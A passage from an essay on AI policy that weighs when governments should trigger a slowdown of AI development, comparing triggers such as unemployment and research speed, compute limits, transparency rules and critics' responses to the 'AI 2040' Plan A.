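In the second case, research is already faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to be with superhuman AI researchers, so the response could begin after the most dangerous systems exist. Higher thresholds leave even less time. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, superintelligence follows TED-AI after two months in the default path of *AI 2040*, so a rule that required six months of measurements at the TED-AI level would take effect too late.

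Preparation can shorten the delay. If officials had their measurements, legal powers and equipment in place and could act within three months, research in the fast case would have reached only 4 times the old pace and made about nine months' worth of progress. This is a strong reason to develop monitoring equipment before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

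Buterin suggests using triggers to settle the political argument. People who expect AI to remain normal and people who expect superintelligence would agree on a list of events, such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25%. If enough of them happened within a set period, both sides would become much more open to a slowdown. Each side should accept the deal, because each expects events to prove it right. Zvi likes the idea in theory, but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since companies and governments have pressed ahead despite many things that people once considered obvious alarms.

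The choice of trigger also matters. Unemployment is easy to measure and hard for an AI company to conceal, but it might not rise much during a one-year takeoff, because employers take time to replace people. The speed of AI research should change earlier, but outsiders depend on the companies for most of the data. A trigger based on research speed can also give a false alarm, since research could double in speed and then slow down for lack of chips. A government could combine the two triggers by starting cheap preparations when research accelerates and imposing costly restrictions only if the acceleration continues.

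Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic quoted by Zvi, argues against acting too early by asking what anyone could have learned about making a 2026 model safe if development had paused in 2023. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, replies that Plan A would advance AI quickly to expert level and only then pause development. This partly answers the objection, since researchers would have very capable systems to study. But the pause would also begin close to the capability level at which a failed agreement would be most dangerous.

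### What to do at any level

Some measures are useful whether AI stays near human level or goes far beyond it. Better software security and pandemic defences protect against ordinary criminals and diseases as well as AI. Protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help officials tell whether a dangerous acceleration is happening. Kokotajlo supports both, and also wants chips to be tracked.

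Some transparency makes sense at any assumed level of capability, but how much is wise depends on the level. Publishing safety tests carries little risk at any level. Publishing every algorithm, as Plan A requires, is much riskier if a small group could use the algorithms to build something dangerous on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project opposes releasing the weights of frontier models for a similar reason, since terrorists or covert projects could use them.

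The effect of limits on computing power depends more on the growth path than on the assumed level of capability. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, that companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computing power would affect the length of the tasks AI can do. The model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, and task length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If task length doubles every four months, halving the growth rate of computing power would make it double every eight months instead.

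If software can improve rapidly on fixed hardware, a limit on chips would slow AI less. Chip restrictions are therefore most reliable when takeoff is slow, which is also when they are least urgent. To stop a software explosion, regulators would also have to restrict what companies do with the chips they already have, which requires much closer inspection.

The most drastic measures make sense only under particular assumptions. Moving data centres to where a rival can bomb them, for example, would be absurd if AI remained a normal technology. Ramez Naam, another critic whom Zvi quotes, considers Plan A's controls likely to lead to authoritarianism, and thinks steep diminishing returns make a software explosion improbable. He says evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and plausibly antisocial AI goals would change his mind. Better measurements of research speed could provide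 evidence of a fast takeoff, and governments can start collecting them without agreeing on how capable superintelligence will be.
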